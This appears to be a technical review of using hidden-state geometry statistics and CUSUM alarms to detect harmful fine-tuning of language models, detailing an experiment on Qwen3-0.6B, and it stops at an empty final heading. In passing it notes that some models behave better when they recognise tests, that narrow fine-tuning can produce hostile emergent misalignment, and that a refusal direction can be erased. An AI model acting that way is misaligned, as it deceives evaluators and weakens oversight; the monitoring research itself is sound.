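# Representation geometry statistics as early warnings of harmful fine-tuning

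## What the statistics measure and what an early warning must do

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to give a general model a house style, a specialist vocabulary or a new skill. In the most common form, the model predicts each next word of the training texts, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that define it) to improve the predictions slightly. This procedure does nothing to protect abilities that the new dataset does not exercise.

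Fine-tuning can damage a model in several ways. The model may lose capability. In catastrophic forgetting, training on new data worsens its predictions on the old kind of text. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) notes that small models are especially prone to this. The model may also become less honest and assert things it would earlier have denied or hedged. It may start to answer requests it used to refuse, such as requests for help with a poison, sometimes because someone trained it to and sometimes as a side effect of training on harmless data. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can also lead to broad harmful behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. In the best-known example, the dataset was code with undisclosed security flaws, and the model afterwards gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

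Fine-tuning now also takes few computing resources, largely because of LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The developer freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small addition, $BA$, so the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. Here $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, and $r$ is often 32 or less when $W_0$ has thousands of rows and columns. Developers can therefore make many variants of one base model, and each may need checking.

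The obvious check is behavioural evaluation, which means putting questions to the model and scoring its answers. This is slow because the model has to generate many answers and a human or another model has to judge them, while a training run may save a new checkpoint (a copy of the model at one point in training) every few minutes. An evaluation also covers only the questions its designers thought of, and few people would think to ask a coding assistant what it would do with absolute power. Some models recognise tests and behave better in them, and for these models a clean score is weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

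Representation geometry statistics are a proposed supplement to evaluation suites. Each one summarizes the shape of a model's internal activations, or the size of its weights, as a single number that can be computed without labelled examples. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) asks the practical question of whether an operator can notice damage before the evaluation suite has run. Wang's measurements on a small model were fast, taking about seven seconds each on one consumer-class graphics card.

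### Hidden states and their spectrum

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of $d$ numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. In Qwen3-0.6B, the small model Wang used, $d$ is 1,024, so each hidden state is a point in 1,024-dimensional space.

To compare two checkpoints one has to give both the same input, or a change in the statistic might come from the text. Monitors therefore run a fixed reference text through every checkpoint. Wang's had 256 passages, about 31,000 tokens in all, and none of them appeared in any training set. Stack the hidden states of one layer as the rows $z_1, \dots, z_N$ of a matrix $Z$, write $\bar z$ for their mean, and the covariance matrix is

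$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^{\top}.$$

The eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ of the covariance matrix give the variance of the cloud of points along perpendicular directions, largest first. This list is the covariance spectrum. A round cloud has a flat spectrum, and a cigar-shaped cloud has one large eigenvalue followed by small ones.

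$N$ rows can vary in at most $N-1$ directions around their mean, so a monitor that averages each of 256 passages into one vector can never count more than 255 directions. Two values are comparable only if they come from the same number of tokens.

The spectrum also doesn't record which direction each eigenvalue belongs to, so two models that use entirely different directions for entirely different purposes can have identical eigenvalues. This matters for detecting a loss of refusal. Interpretability researchers have found that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in hidden-state space, along which harmful and harmless requests differ. If this refusal direction is erased, the model rarely refuses. It is one direction among a thousand or several thousand, so its loss may not visibly change the eigenvalues, especially when the reference text contains no harmful requests.

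### Counting directions

Anisotropy means that hidden states spread unevenly over directions. The word has two meanings in this literature, with two formulas:

$$\text{average cosine} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{\langle z_i, z_j\rangle}{\|z_i\|\,\|z_j\|}, \qquad \text{top share} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

The cosine version is older. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), Ethayarajh measured it in three early language models and took a high value as a sign that all the vectors occupy a narrow cone. In GPT-2, the average was around 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer, where even unrelated words pointed in almost the same direction. In *The Shape of Learning* (2023), Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues instead used the top share, after subtracting the mean.

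The remaining statistics of this family are soft counts of the directions in use. An ordinary matrix rank counts every eigenvalue above zero, however tiny, which is useless here because rounding error alone makes almost all of them positive. The covariance effective rank turns the eigenvalues into proportions and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\Big), \qquad q_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

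RankMe, which Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed for vision models, is the same entropy count over the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the matrix $Z$ itself:

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j} + \epsilon,$$

with $\epsilon$ a tiny constant for numerical stability. The participation ratio uses squares in place of an entropy:

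$$PR = \frac{\big(\sum_k \lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

If $n$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly $n$. If one of those $n$ eigenvalues shrinks, the ratio falls to a value between $n-1$ and $n$, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer lower bound on the rank.

These formulas can give different direction counts for the same data, although they look similar and code written for one sometimes computes another. In a toy model with four dimensions and eigenvalues 97, 1, 1 and 1, the proportions are 0.97 and three times 0.01. Their entropy is about 0.168, so the covariance effective rank is $e^{0.168}$, or about 1.18. The participation ratio is $100^2/(97^2+3)$, or about 1.06. For RankMe on centred data (with the mean subtracted first), the singular values are proportional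 to the square roots of the eigenvalues, about 9.85, 1, 1 and 1. This reduces the largest direction's proportion from 97% to about 77%, and RankMe comes out at about 2.2.

The difference in level matters because the three statistics don't always move together. Suppose fine-tuning changes the eigenvalues to 90, 10, 0 and 0, so that two minor directions vanish and one grows.

| Eigenvalues | Top share | Covariance effective rank | Participation ratio | Centred RankMe |
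|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.97 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 2.2 |
| 90, 10, 0, 0 | 0.90 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1.8 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The covariance effective rank and the participation ratio have gone up, and RankMe has gone down. An operator watching for falling rank would therefore get an alarm only from RankMe, even though all three statistics are computed from the same data. They move differently because they give different weights to the tail of small eigenvalues. RankMe uses the square roots of the eigenvalues, which enlarges the tail, so it falls when the two directions are lost. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so the tail has almost no effect on it. The covariance effective rank gives the tail an intermediate weight, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) also warns that it can differ from the participation ratio when the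 tail is heavy.

Centring makes as much difference as the choice of formula. The original RankMe does not subtract the mean, and language models' hidden states have large means. The singular values then reflect the mean as well as the spread around it, because $Z^{\top}Z/N \approx \Sigma + \bar z\bar z^{\top}$ for large $N$. Suppose a cloud has variance 1 in each of four directions and its centre is at a squared distance of 96 from the origin. Without centring, the eigenvalues of $Z^{\top}Z/N$ are 97, 1, 1, 1 and RankMe is 2.2. With centring, they are 1, 1, 1, 1 and RankMe is 4. The two meanings of anisotropy also give opposite results for this cloud, since its average cosine is about 0.96, close to the maximum, while its top share is 0.25, the lowest value possible in four dimensions.

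Finally, confusion can arise over what is being measured. Kulkarni and colleagues apply the RankMe formula, under the name effective rank, to the unembedding matrix, the weight matrix that turns final hidden states into scores for each word. The result depends only on those weights and requires no reference text, so it can stay the same while the geometry of the hidden states changes.

### Lengths and comparisons with the starting model

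Fine-tuning can change the size of vectors and matrices as well as their spread. The usual measure of a weight matrix's size is its Frobenius norm, $\|W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{ij} W_{ij}^2}$. Norm growth is an increase during training in the size of the weights, the update or the hidden states. The size of the update is $\|W_t - W_0\|_F$, where $W_t$ is the matrix at step $t$. Under LoRA, this is $\|BA\|_F$ up to a fixed scaling constant.

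Drift applies the same idea to hidden states on the reference text:

$$D_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|z_i^{(t)} - z_i^{(0)}\big\|.$$

It measures how far each token's vector has moved since the start. Variants that average the token vectors before subtracting give smaller values because movements in opposite directions cancel.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two sets of hidden states in a way that ignores some kinds of travel. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks with one another. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the starting model's and the checkpoint's hidden states for the same $n$ tokens. The matrix $K = XX^{\top}$ then contains the inner product of every pair of tokens in the first model, and $L = YY^{\top}$ the same for the second. With $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf 1\mathbf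 1^{\top}$, which removes the mean, the form given in *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on forgetting, is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle HKH,\, HLH\rangle_F}{\|HKH\|_F\,\|HLH\|_F}.$$

A CKA score of 1 means that the similarities between tokens are the same in both models, up to a common scale. Rotating the whole space or stretching it evenly leaves CKA unchanged. If fine-tuning doubled the length of every hidden state, drift would be large but CKA would still be 1.

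CKA can misstate how much a representation has changed. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that moving a single point far enough from the rest can push the score close to zero, even if every other point stays where it was. It also cites earlier work by other researchers in which deleting low-variance directions reduced what a simple classifier could read from the representation but barely changed CKA. The second failure is worse for a safety monitor, because a behaviour that depends on a low-variance direction could disappear without much effect on the score.

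Average cosine, top share, the three direction counts and the plain weight norm need only the current model. Drift, CKA and the size of an update also need the starting model, although a LoRA user already has the update as a separate file, and anyone can store the starting model's hidden states once and reuse them. Nobody knows a universally healthy value for any of these statistics, and Garrido and colleagues advise comparing RankMe only between runs of the same training method. So even the statistics that need only the current model have to be compared with a baseline, usually their value at the start of the run.

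### Massive activations

A few extreme activations can distort these statistics. In most language models, a few coordinates at a few tokens take values thousands of times larger than those around them. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and loosely defined them as activations with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of their hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was around 2,000, against a median of 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 activations met the criterion, always in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

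The model depends on these four values, though they look like a defect. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero, the model's average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37% and its predictions on ordinary text became worthless. Fixing them at their averages changed almost nothing, so the model evidently uses them as constants. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces their appearance to a single input coordinate of one feed-forward block, at a position that is fixed for each model.

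Their effect on the spectrum follows from a short theorem in a paper by Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. Let $c$ be the squared length of the first token's hidden state divided by the summed squared lengths of all the others, and let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measure how far the others line up with it. The top direction's share of the total, without centring, is then at least

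$$\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}.$$

If one of 1,000 token vectors is 1,000 times longer than the rest, $c$ is about 1,001, and the top direction holds at least 99.9% of the total however the other 999 are arranged, even with no alignment. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the causal claim in Llama 3 8B by blocking the step that inflates the first token. The entropy of the spectrum, which otherwise dropped to 0.02 in the middle layers, stayed between 0.4 and 0.5.

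A covariance effective rank computed on such raw states is near 1 even in a good model, so it has no room to fall and is useless as an early warning. The standard fix, RMS normalisation, rescales every token to the same length, $z_i \leftarrow \sqrt d\, z_i/\|z_i\|$, before computing the statistic. In the example, the long token then counts for one part in a thousand. When Wang applied RMS normalisation to a middle layer of an untouched checkpoint, the covariance effective rank rose from about 1 to about 309. RankMe is much less affected by the problem because of the square root.

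Normalisation removes the lengths of the hidden states, so a monitor that tracks their growth has to record them beforehand. It also makes the average cosine and the total variance redundant with each other. Wang points out that when all tokens have squared length $d$, the average cosine equals exactly $1 - \operatorname{tr}\Sigma/d$, where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the total variance, so a change in both counts as one piece of evidence.

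Rescaling tokens deals with the few giant tokens but leaves in place any coordinate that is large at every token. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) examined four models and found that, in one layer of one of them, a single coordinate out of 768 supplied 88% of the average cosine. Wang equates such "rogue dimensions" with massive activations, but the two may not be the same. Sun and colleagues found ten coordinates in LLaMA2-7B that are large across many tokens, and none of them was a coordinate where massive activations occur.

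### Where the falling-rank expectation comes from

Many people who monitor these statistics expect rank to fall when something goes wrong with a model. Wang traces this expectation chiefly to self-supervised vision, where networks learn from unlabelled pictures by giving similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. A network can meet that objective trivially by giving every picture the same vector. Designers add countermeasures, but a milder failure remains. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained a standard network of this type and found that a number of its 128 output dimensions had variance close to zero, which they called dimensional collapse. The same concern motivated RankMe. Garrido and colleagues tested it on 110 vision models trained by five methods. Within a method, higher rank generally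 went with better classification, though on some tasks the model with the highest rank was not the best.

A second source is language research. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, found that the learned vectors for words crowd into a narrow cone. They attribute this to training, in which each step pulls the correct word's vector towards the current hidden state and pushes all other words' vectors away from it. Rare words are almost never correct, so nearly every step pushes their vectors away, in much the same direction. Spreading the vectors out again lowered their language model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 2 points and improved their translations by about 1 point on the usual scale. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the geometry and performance improved.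 But the result concerns the word vectors of models in training and may not carry over to fine-tuning a finished model.

The third source is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn new things as training continues. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) found that a falling effective rank was strongly associated with poor performance in networks that learn to play games. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes how a network loses the useful properties of its random starting weights as it loses plasticity.

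None of these settings closely resembles the fine-tuning of a language model. Training on next-word prediction doesn't reward a model for giving every context the same vector, because the model would then predict badly. High anisotropy is also normal in healthy training. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that it rose and then settled during the pretraining of several language models, and that it peaked in the middle layers. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers first treated it as a pathology and later doubted that view. The expectation that rank will fall is a reasonable hypothesis borrowed from other fields, and the title of Wang's paper states an exception to it.

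### Three tests for a warning

The first requirement for a statistic is that it change more when fine-tuning does damage than it does in ordinary runs. Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, and two harmless runs with different random seeds produce slightly different models. Successive checkpoints of one run are very similar, so treating each as a separate observation exaggerates the evidence. Wang therefore counts each run as one observation, however many times it was probed.

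The second test is whether the statistic separates harmful from harmless fine-tuning, because a statistic can move during both. Drift, for example, is large whenever training has changed the model a lot, including when a developer teaches it a new language. The usual score for separation is AUROC, the probability that the monitor ranks a random dangerous checkpoint above a random safe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. If all the dangerous checkpoints come late in training and all the safe ones early, a simple count of training steps also scores 1, so a fair comparison sets harmful runs against harmless runs of similar length and strength.

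Third, the alarm has to come early. Lead time is the step at which a comparison test detects the damage minus the step at which the alarm sounds, so a negative value means that the alarm came late. Lead time therefore depends on the choice of comparison test. A behavioural evaluation that runs once a day is easy to beat. Held-out loss, the model's average prediction error on text it did not train on, is much harder to beat. As Wang stresses, it needs no labels either, because the next word in the text is the answer. But prediction error on everyday prose may not show that a model has stopped refusing, and in that case the right comparison is a behavioural test of refusal. Lead time should also be reported with a false positive rate, because an alarm that sounds at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead time and is worthless. How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends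 on how rare real damage is and how much work each alarm takes to investigate.

Every formula above is unsupervised, meaning that it can be computed without labels for which checkpoints are dangerous. An alarm also needs a threshold, and setting one requires some labels. One method is to record the statistic in several runs believed to be healthy and sound the alarm when a new run leaves their range. Wang set thresholds this way, then counted false alarms on a separate healthy run, because the runs used to set such a threshold cannot trigger false alarms. The method still depends on someone's judgement that the runs were healthy, but it needs no examples of damage.

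The alternative is to collect damaged and undamaged runs and pick the threshold that best separates them. This produces a trained classifier with one input, and its accuracy may not carry over to kinds of damage missing from the collection. The fitting is often less visible. Someone who tries six statistics at twenty layers, in both directions, and reports the combination that best caught the known bad runs has also fitted to the labels, even if the final threshold is a round number.

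## A controlled test on Qwen3-0.6B

Wang ran the most direct test so far of whether these statistics give early warning of lost capability. Wang damaged a small model in known ways and measured the damage by held-out loss. The statistics responded to every kind of damage in the detector test, but held-out loss nearly always responded at least as early.

### An undamaged model that looks collapsed

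Wang first measured the released Qwen3-0.6B model before any further training. The measurements cover layer 14 and the last of the model's 28 layers, with and without RMS normalisation.

| Layer | Tokens | Top share | Covariance effective rank | RankMe | Centred RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | raw | 0.995 | 1.06 | 120 | 121 |
| 14 | normalised | 0.058 | 309 | 718 | 782 |
| Last | raw | 0.134 | 193 | 771 | 823 |
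| Last | normalised | 0.131 | 192 | 765 | 818 |

On the raw states of layer 14, one direction holds 99.5% of the variance, and the covariance effective rank is 1.06 out of a possible 1,024. The effective rank would be about 1.03 if the other 0.5% of the variance lay in a single direction, and about 1.07 if it were spread evenly over all 1,023 remaining directions. Changes in how that 0.5% is spread can therefore move the statistic by only 0.04, so a monitor could learn little from it. RankMe is about 120 on the same data and still has room to fall, although normalisation also raises it sixfold.

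The model is healthy, and massive activations cause the apparent collapse. Mao and colleagues studied six models from four families, including Qwen. They describe how the connections that add each block's input to its output carry these activations through the middle layers at roughly constant size, which makes a middle layer a bad place to measure raw states. Normalisation changes little at the last layer, because Wang took those states after the model's own final normalisation step. The remaining experiments all use normalised tokens from the last layer.

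### Damaging the model on purpose

All the runs used full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, rather than LoRA. The healthy recipe used Dolly, a public collection of about 15,000 instructions with answers. The recipe's learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment, was 0.00001 after a 20-step warm-up. The reference text came from a part of Dolly not used for training, so it was similar to the healthy training data.

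In the repeated-data runs, the model cycled through only eight Dolly examples. If each example fills one sequence, the model trains on it about 500 times in 1,000 steps of four sequences each. The high-learning-rate runs used 15 times the learning rate of the healthy runs and no warm-up. The narrow-domain runs used only one category of Dolly question. They raised held-out loss by just 2.2%, which Wang considers too little to call damage, so they serve as a control.

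Wang chose the severity of the learning-rate damage by looking only at loss. At 8 times the healthy rate, the model recovered after the early steps. At 25 and 40 times, it collapsed within 25 steps, too quickly for any monitor to give a useful warning. Wang chose 15 times, which caused lasting damage more slowly. The experiment therefore doesn't cover collapses too abrupt for early warning.

Each recipe ran for 1,000 steps with three random seeds. The table below gives the averages at the end of training. Its last three columns show how far each statistic ended from its average in the healthy runs, in combined standard deviations across seeds.

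| Recipe | Held-out loss | Covariance effective rank | Effective rank, difference | Centred RankMe, difference | Average cosine, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.53 | 174.8 | | | |
| Repeated data | 4.43 | 329.2 | +10.7 | +13.5 | −17.6 |
| High learning rate | 3.15 | 183.2 | +1.9 | −3.6 | −7.8 |
| Narrow domain | 2.59 | 179.4 | +2.4 | +4.2 | −7.5 |

A difference of 10 or 13 is far outside the variation between seeds, but with only three runs per recipe, the standard deviations are too rough to convert it into a probability.

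Repeated data did the most harm. Held-out loss ended 75% higher than in the healthy runs, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from 13 to 84. Meanwhile, the covariance effective rank nearly doubled and centred RankMe rose from 812.6 to 877.9. This happened with all three seeds. An operator who took high rank as a sign of health would have judged the most damaged models to be the healthiest.

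A high learning rate raised loss by about 25% and lowered centred RankMe, as usually expected. The covariance effective rank rose slightly, which Wang attributes to seed noise. The original, uncentred RankMe was inconsistent. In a second set of high-learning-rate runs, which started from a partly fine-tuned checkpoint, it changed by +14.4, +10.5 and −1.5, while centred RankMe fell every time, by 4.7, 6.7 and 16.4. This is probably because the mean hidden state shrank. For normalised tokens, the average cosine is almost exactly the squared length of the mean divided by $d$, and the average cosine fell under this recipe. A shorter mean accounts for less of the uncentred spectrum, which raises uncentred RankMe even as the spread around the mean contracts.

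The average cosine responded about as strongly to a change in the training data as to real damage, which makes it hard to use for telling harmful fine-tuning from harmless. The narrow-domain control moved it by 7.5 standard deviations, almost as far as the high learning rate did, but increased the loss by less than a tenth as much. The average cosine was the only channel that moved in a consistent direction, ending below its healthy value under every recipe.

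Whether effective rank rises or falls also depends on the baseline. The released model had a covariance effective rank of 192 at this layer, and healthy fine-tuning lowered it to 175. The high-learning-rate and narrow-domain runs ended at 183 and 179, lower than the released model but higher than healthy fine-tuning. Only repeated data moved effective rank in the same direction relative to both baselines.

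### Dispersion as against collapse

Repeated data spread the variance across more directions, which Wang calls dispersion. This is the opposite of a collapse, in which variance concentrates in fewer directions. The largest eigenvalue fell from 84.8 to 74.5 while the total variance rose from 650 to 820, so the top direction's share dropped from 13% to 9% and the variance in all other directions grew by about a third. Because the tokens' hidden states have fixed length, the total variance also determines the average cosine between them. It fell from about 0.37 to 0.20, meaning the hidden states pointed in less similar directions than before.

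The covariance matrix kept its full rank throughout, so numerical failure does not explain the change. The statistics levelled off by step 200 and stayed there until step 1,000. Wang observed this redistribution of variance but did not establish why memorising eight examples causes it.

Rank also rises during fine-tuning that developers carry out deliberately. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through its published post-training. Their statistic rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning on example answers, rose again during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. They call it RankMe, but it is the covariance effective rank, because their formula uses covariance eigenvalues.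 Li and colleagues suggest that the increase reflects memorisation of the training instructions, with some loss of robustness on other data. Their evidence is mostly correlational, but it shows that rank can rise in a normal pipeline, so reversing the traditional alarm to sound when rank rises would not solve the problem.

### The design of the detector test

The endpoint comparison shows that the statistics change, but not whether they change early. When runs follow different recipes from step 0, no healthy run turns bad partway through, so a detector has no change to find. For the timing test, Wang therefore started healthy and damaged runs from the same checkpoint. With each of three seeds, Wang trained a model for 300 healthy steps, saved a checkpoint that included the optimiser's internal state, and started four branches from it. One branch continued the healthy training, and the other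 three switched to repeated data, a high learning rate or a domain shift. Each branch ran for 600 steps, with measurements every 10 steps.

The domain-shift branch trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at eight times the healthy learning rate. Wang again used only loss to set the severity. The branch had to end with a held-out loss at least 0.30 above the healthy branch's, and to cross that threshold at least 50 steps after the fork. Lower learning rates raised the loss by at most 0.11. The chosen rate raised it by about 0.44, and the loss crossed the threshold after 190 to 220 steps.

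The detector watches five statistics, or channels. Three of them are centred RankMe, the covariance effective rank and the average cosine. Another, $k_{95}$, is the smallest number of leading directions that together hold 95% of the variance. The last channel is the anisotropy deficit,

$$\Delta H = \frac{d}{2}\log\frac{T}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\lambda_i,$$

where $T$ is the total variance. This equals $d/2$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the arithmetic and geometric means of the eigenvalues. It is zero when all eigenvalues are equal and grows as they become more unequal. Because of the logarithm, very small eigenvalues affect it strongly.

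Healthy runs drift too, so an alarm that reacts to any single unusual value would be unreliable. Wang used CUSUM, a cumulative-sum test that E. S. Page devised in 1954 for industrial quality control. It converts each measurement $x_t$ into a deviation from the healthy average, in standard deviations, $z_t = (x_t - \mu)/\sigma$, and keeps two running totals:

$$S_t^{+} = \max(0,\ S_{t-1}^{+} + z_t - k), \qquad S_t^{-} = \max(0,\ S_{t-1}^{-} - z_t - k).$$

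$S^{+}$ accumulates upward deviations and $S^{-}$ downward ones. Each measurement also subtracts a slack $k$, here 0.5, so the totals fall back to zero when deviations are small. The alarm sounds when either total exceeds a threshold $h$. If $h$ is 5 and a statistic settles two standard deviations above its healthy average, each measurement adds 1.5 and the alarm sounds at the fourth. A single jump of three standard deviations adds only 2.5, and the total returns to zero over the next five measurements if the statistic returns to average. Both totals are needed because repeated data raises rank and a high learning rate can lower it.

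Wang tested each of the three seeds in turn, computing $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $h$ for each channel from only the healthy branches of the other two. The comparison test used the same data and counted held-out loss as breached when it exceeded its healthy average by three standard deviations. Three seeds and three kinds of damage give nine comparisons, or folds. Wang fixed this protocol before looking at any damaged branch. The closest earlier work, the topological Collapse Index in Kalinowski's *Monitoring Neural Training with Topology* (2026), had no calibrated alarm of this kind.

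### Why two healthy runs cannot certify a false alarm rate

Five channels in two directions make ten tests, and the detector stops at the first alarm from any of them. That multiplies the opportunities for error. If ten independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. These ten aren't independent, since most of them derive from the same eigenvalues, but the union bound holds regardless. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

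$$\Pr(\text{any false alarm by step } H) \le \sum_{j=1}^{10}\Pr(\text{false alarm from test } j \text{ by step } H).$$

To keep the total below 5%, it is enough to hold each test below 0.5%.

The bound is sound, but it requires the detector to meet the 0.5% condition, and two healthy runs cannot show that it does. With two runs, the observed false alarm rate can only be 0, 50% or 100%, so calibration amounts to choosing the lowest threshold at which neither run sets off the alarm. A detector with a true false alarm rate of 50% would pass that check one time in four. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 healthy runs without an alarm. At 9 to 13 minutes per branch on Wang's hardware, those runs would take roughly 90 to 130 hours for this small model, not counting the shared healthy steps, and they would be very expensive for a large model.

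Thresholds set on a small calibration set can produce many false alarms. Wang simulated 12 channels of random noise, using thresholds that produced no alarms on two calibration series. On new series, the individual channels gave false alarms between 4% and 58% of the time, and the combined detector did so 98.5% of the time.

Even with 100 healthy examples for calibration, a detector that aims at a 10% false alarm rate has a non-negligible chance of exceeding 15%, according to *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021). For charts such as CUSUM, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) propose a partial remedy in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*. They resample the healthy data to estimate how uncertain the baseline is, then adjust the chart to allow for that uncertainty. But resampling cannot add variation that is missing from the data, and two runs contain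 very little variation.

### Detection, lead time and false alarms

The table shows how many steps after the fork each alarm sounded. A positive lead means the five-channel alarm came before the loss breach.

| | Repeated data | High learning rate | Domain shift | Healthy branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss breach | 20–30 | 10 | 10 | none |
| Five-channel alarm | 20–30 | 10–20 | 20–60 | 60, 460, 450 |
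| Lead over loss, by seed | +10, −10, 0 | 0, −10, −10 | −10, −20, −50 | |
| Falling centred RankMe alone | none | 10–20 | 20–30, two seeds of three | 530, one seed of three |

The five-channel detector caught all three kinds of damage with every seed, within 10 to 60 steps. It triggered one measurement interval before the loss breach in one of the nine folds, at the same time in two, and later in six. A detector that tracked only falls in centred RankMe never detected repeated data.

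The count of one in nine makes the statistics look somewhat worse than the test justifies, because six of the nine folds left no room for a positive lead. In those folds, which used a high learning rate or a domain shift, loss crossed its threshold at the first measurement after the fork for every seed, so no alarm could have come earlier on a ten-step schedule. An early alarm was possible in the three folds with repeated data, where the leads were +10, −10 and 0 steps. That is still no useful warning, but slower damage or more frequent measurements would test lead time better.

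The false alarms are more serious. The detector raised one on the healthy branch of every held-out seed, at steps 60, 460 and 450, even though its thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives 4 standard deviations as a common threshold.

A tiny difference between healthy seeds caused the false alarm. One seed's centred RankMe was 814.2, while the other two had 812.9 and 813.1. The standard deviation within a run was 0.5. The gap is about 0.15% of the value and has no known practical meaning, but CUSUM adds up a constant offset indefinitely. This seed is about 2.4 standard deviations above the other two, so each measurement adds about 1.9 after the slack, and the total should pass the threshold of 12 at the seventh measurement, or step 70. The alarm came at step 60, also from rising centred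 RankMe.

Wang then subtracted each branch's own value at the fork, which removes constant offsets between seeds. This removed the false alarm on one of the three healthy branches, but the other two still triggered alarms, at steps 140 and 240. The detector also no longer raised an alarm before the loss breach in any fold. Wang devised this correction after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the original test. Alarms on damaged branches still all came within 60 steps, earlier than either remaining false alarm. But an operator watching a new run would not know in advance what cutoff to use, and three seeds are too few to set one.

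The spectrum did provide some diagnostic information. Centred RankMe rose soon after the switch to repeated data and fell soon after the switch to a high learning rate, so the direction of the alarm could help an operator work out what had gone wrong. The domain shift is harder to interpret because the direction depends partly on when the operator looks. For two of the three seeds, centred RankMe first set off the downward alarm, but upward alarms followed between steps 120 and 380, and all three branches ended slightly above their starting value.

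Whether the domain shift was damage is also debatable. Loss on GSM8K test problems improved from 1.40 to 1.10 while loss on Dolly worsened from 2.58 to 2.98, so the model learned the mathematics text and partly forgot the old material. A developer who wanted a mathematics model might accept that. The other two recipes worsened loss on both kinds of text, to averages of 2.25 and 2.63 on GSM8K. The detector raised an alarm in all three cases, and only the GSM8K loss shows that the domain shift succeeded at its own task.

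### Why held-out loss was so hard to beat

Each measurement averages held-out loss over the same text of about 31,000 tokens, so random variation mostly cancels. The standard deviation of this loss in healthy branches was about 0.01, so the loss alarm went off at an increase of around 0.03. The domain shift eventually raised the loss by 0.44.

Loss also records changes in confidence that a right-or-wrong score would miss. If the probability of a correct answer drops from 90% to 60%, the model may still give that answer, but its loss goes up. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that switching from accuracy to a loss-type score raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming problems. Loss also has an advantage over rank. Across 108 small models, Kulkarni and colleagues found that loss on familiar text predicted loss on unfamiliar text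 better than the effective rank of the unembedding matrix did.

The statistics don't save much computing either, because running the reference text through the model to get hidden states also produces the next-token probabilities needed to compute the loss.

Part of loss's advantage comes from the experiment's design, however. Wang defined damage as an increase in held-out loss, chose its severity by loss, and then tested whether anything could come before a sensitive alarm on that same loss. The spectral alarm came at least 130 steps before a less sensitive loss criterion was met. In the domain shift, it went off by step 60, while loss took at least 190 steps to rise by 0.30. Lowering the loss threshold gives an even longer lead over that criterion, so Wang recommends loss as the faster monitor wherever it is available.

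### How far the result reaches

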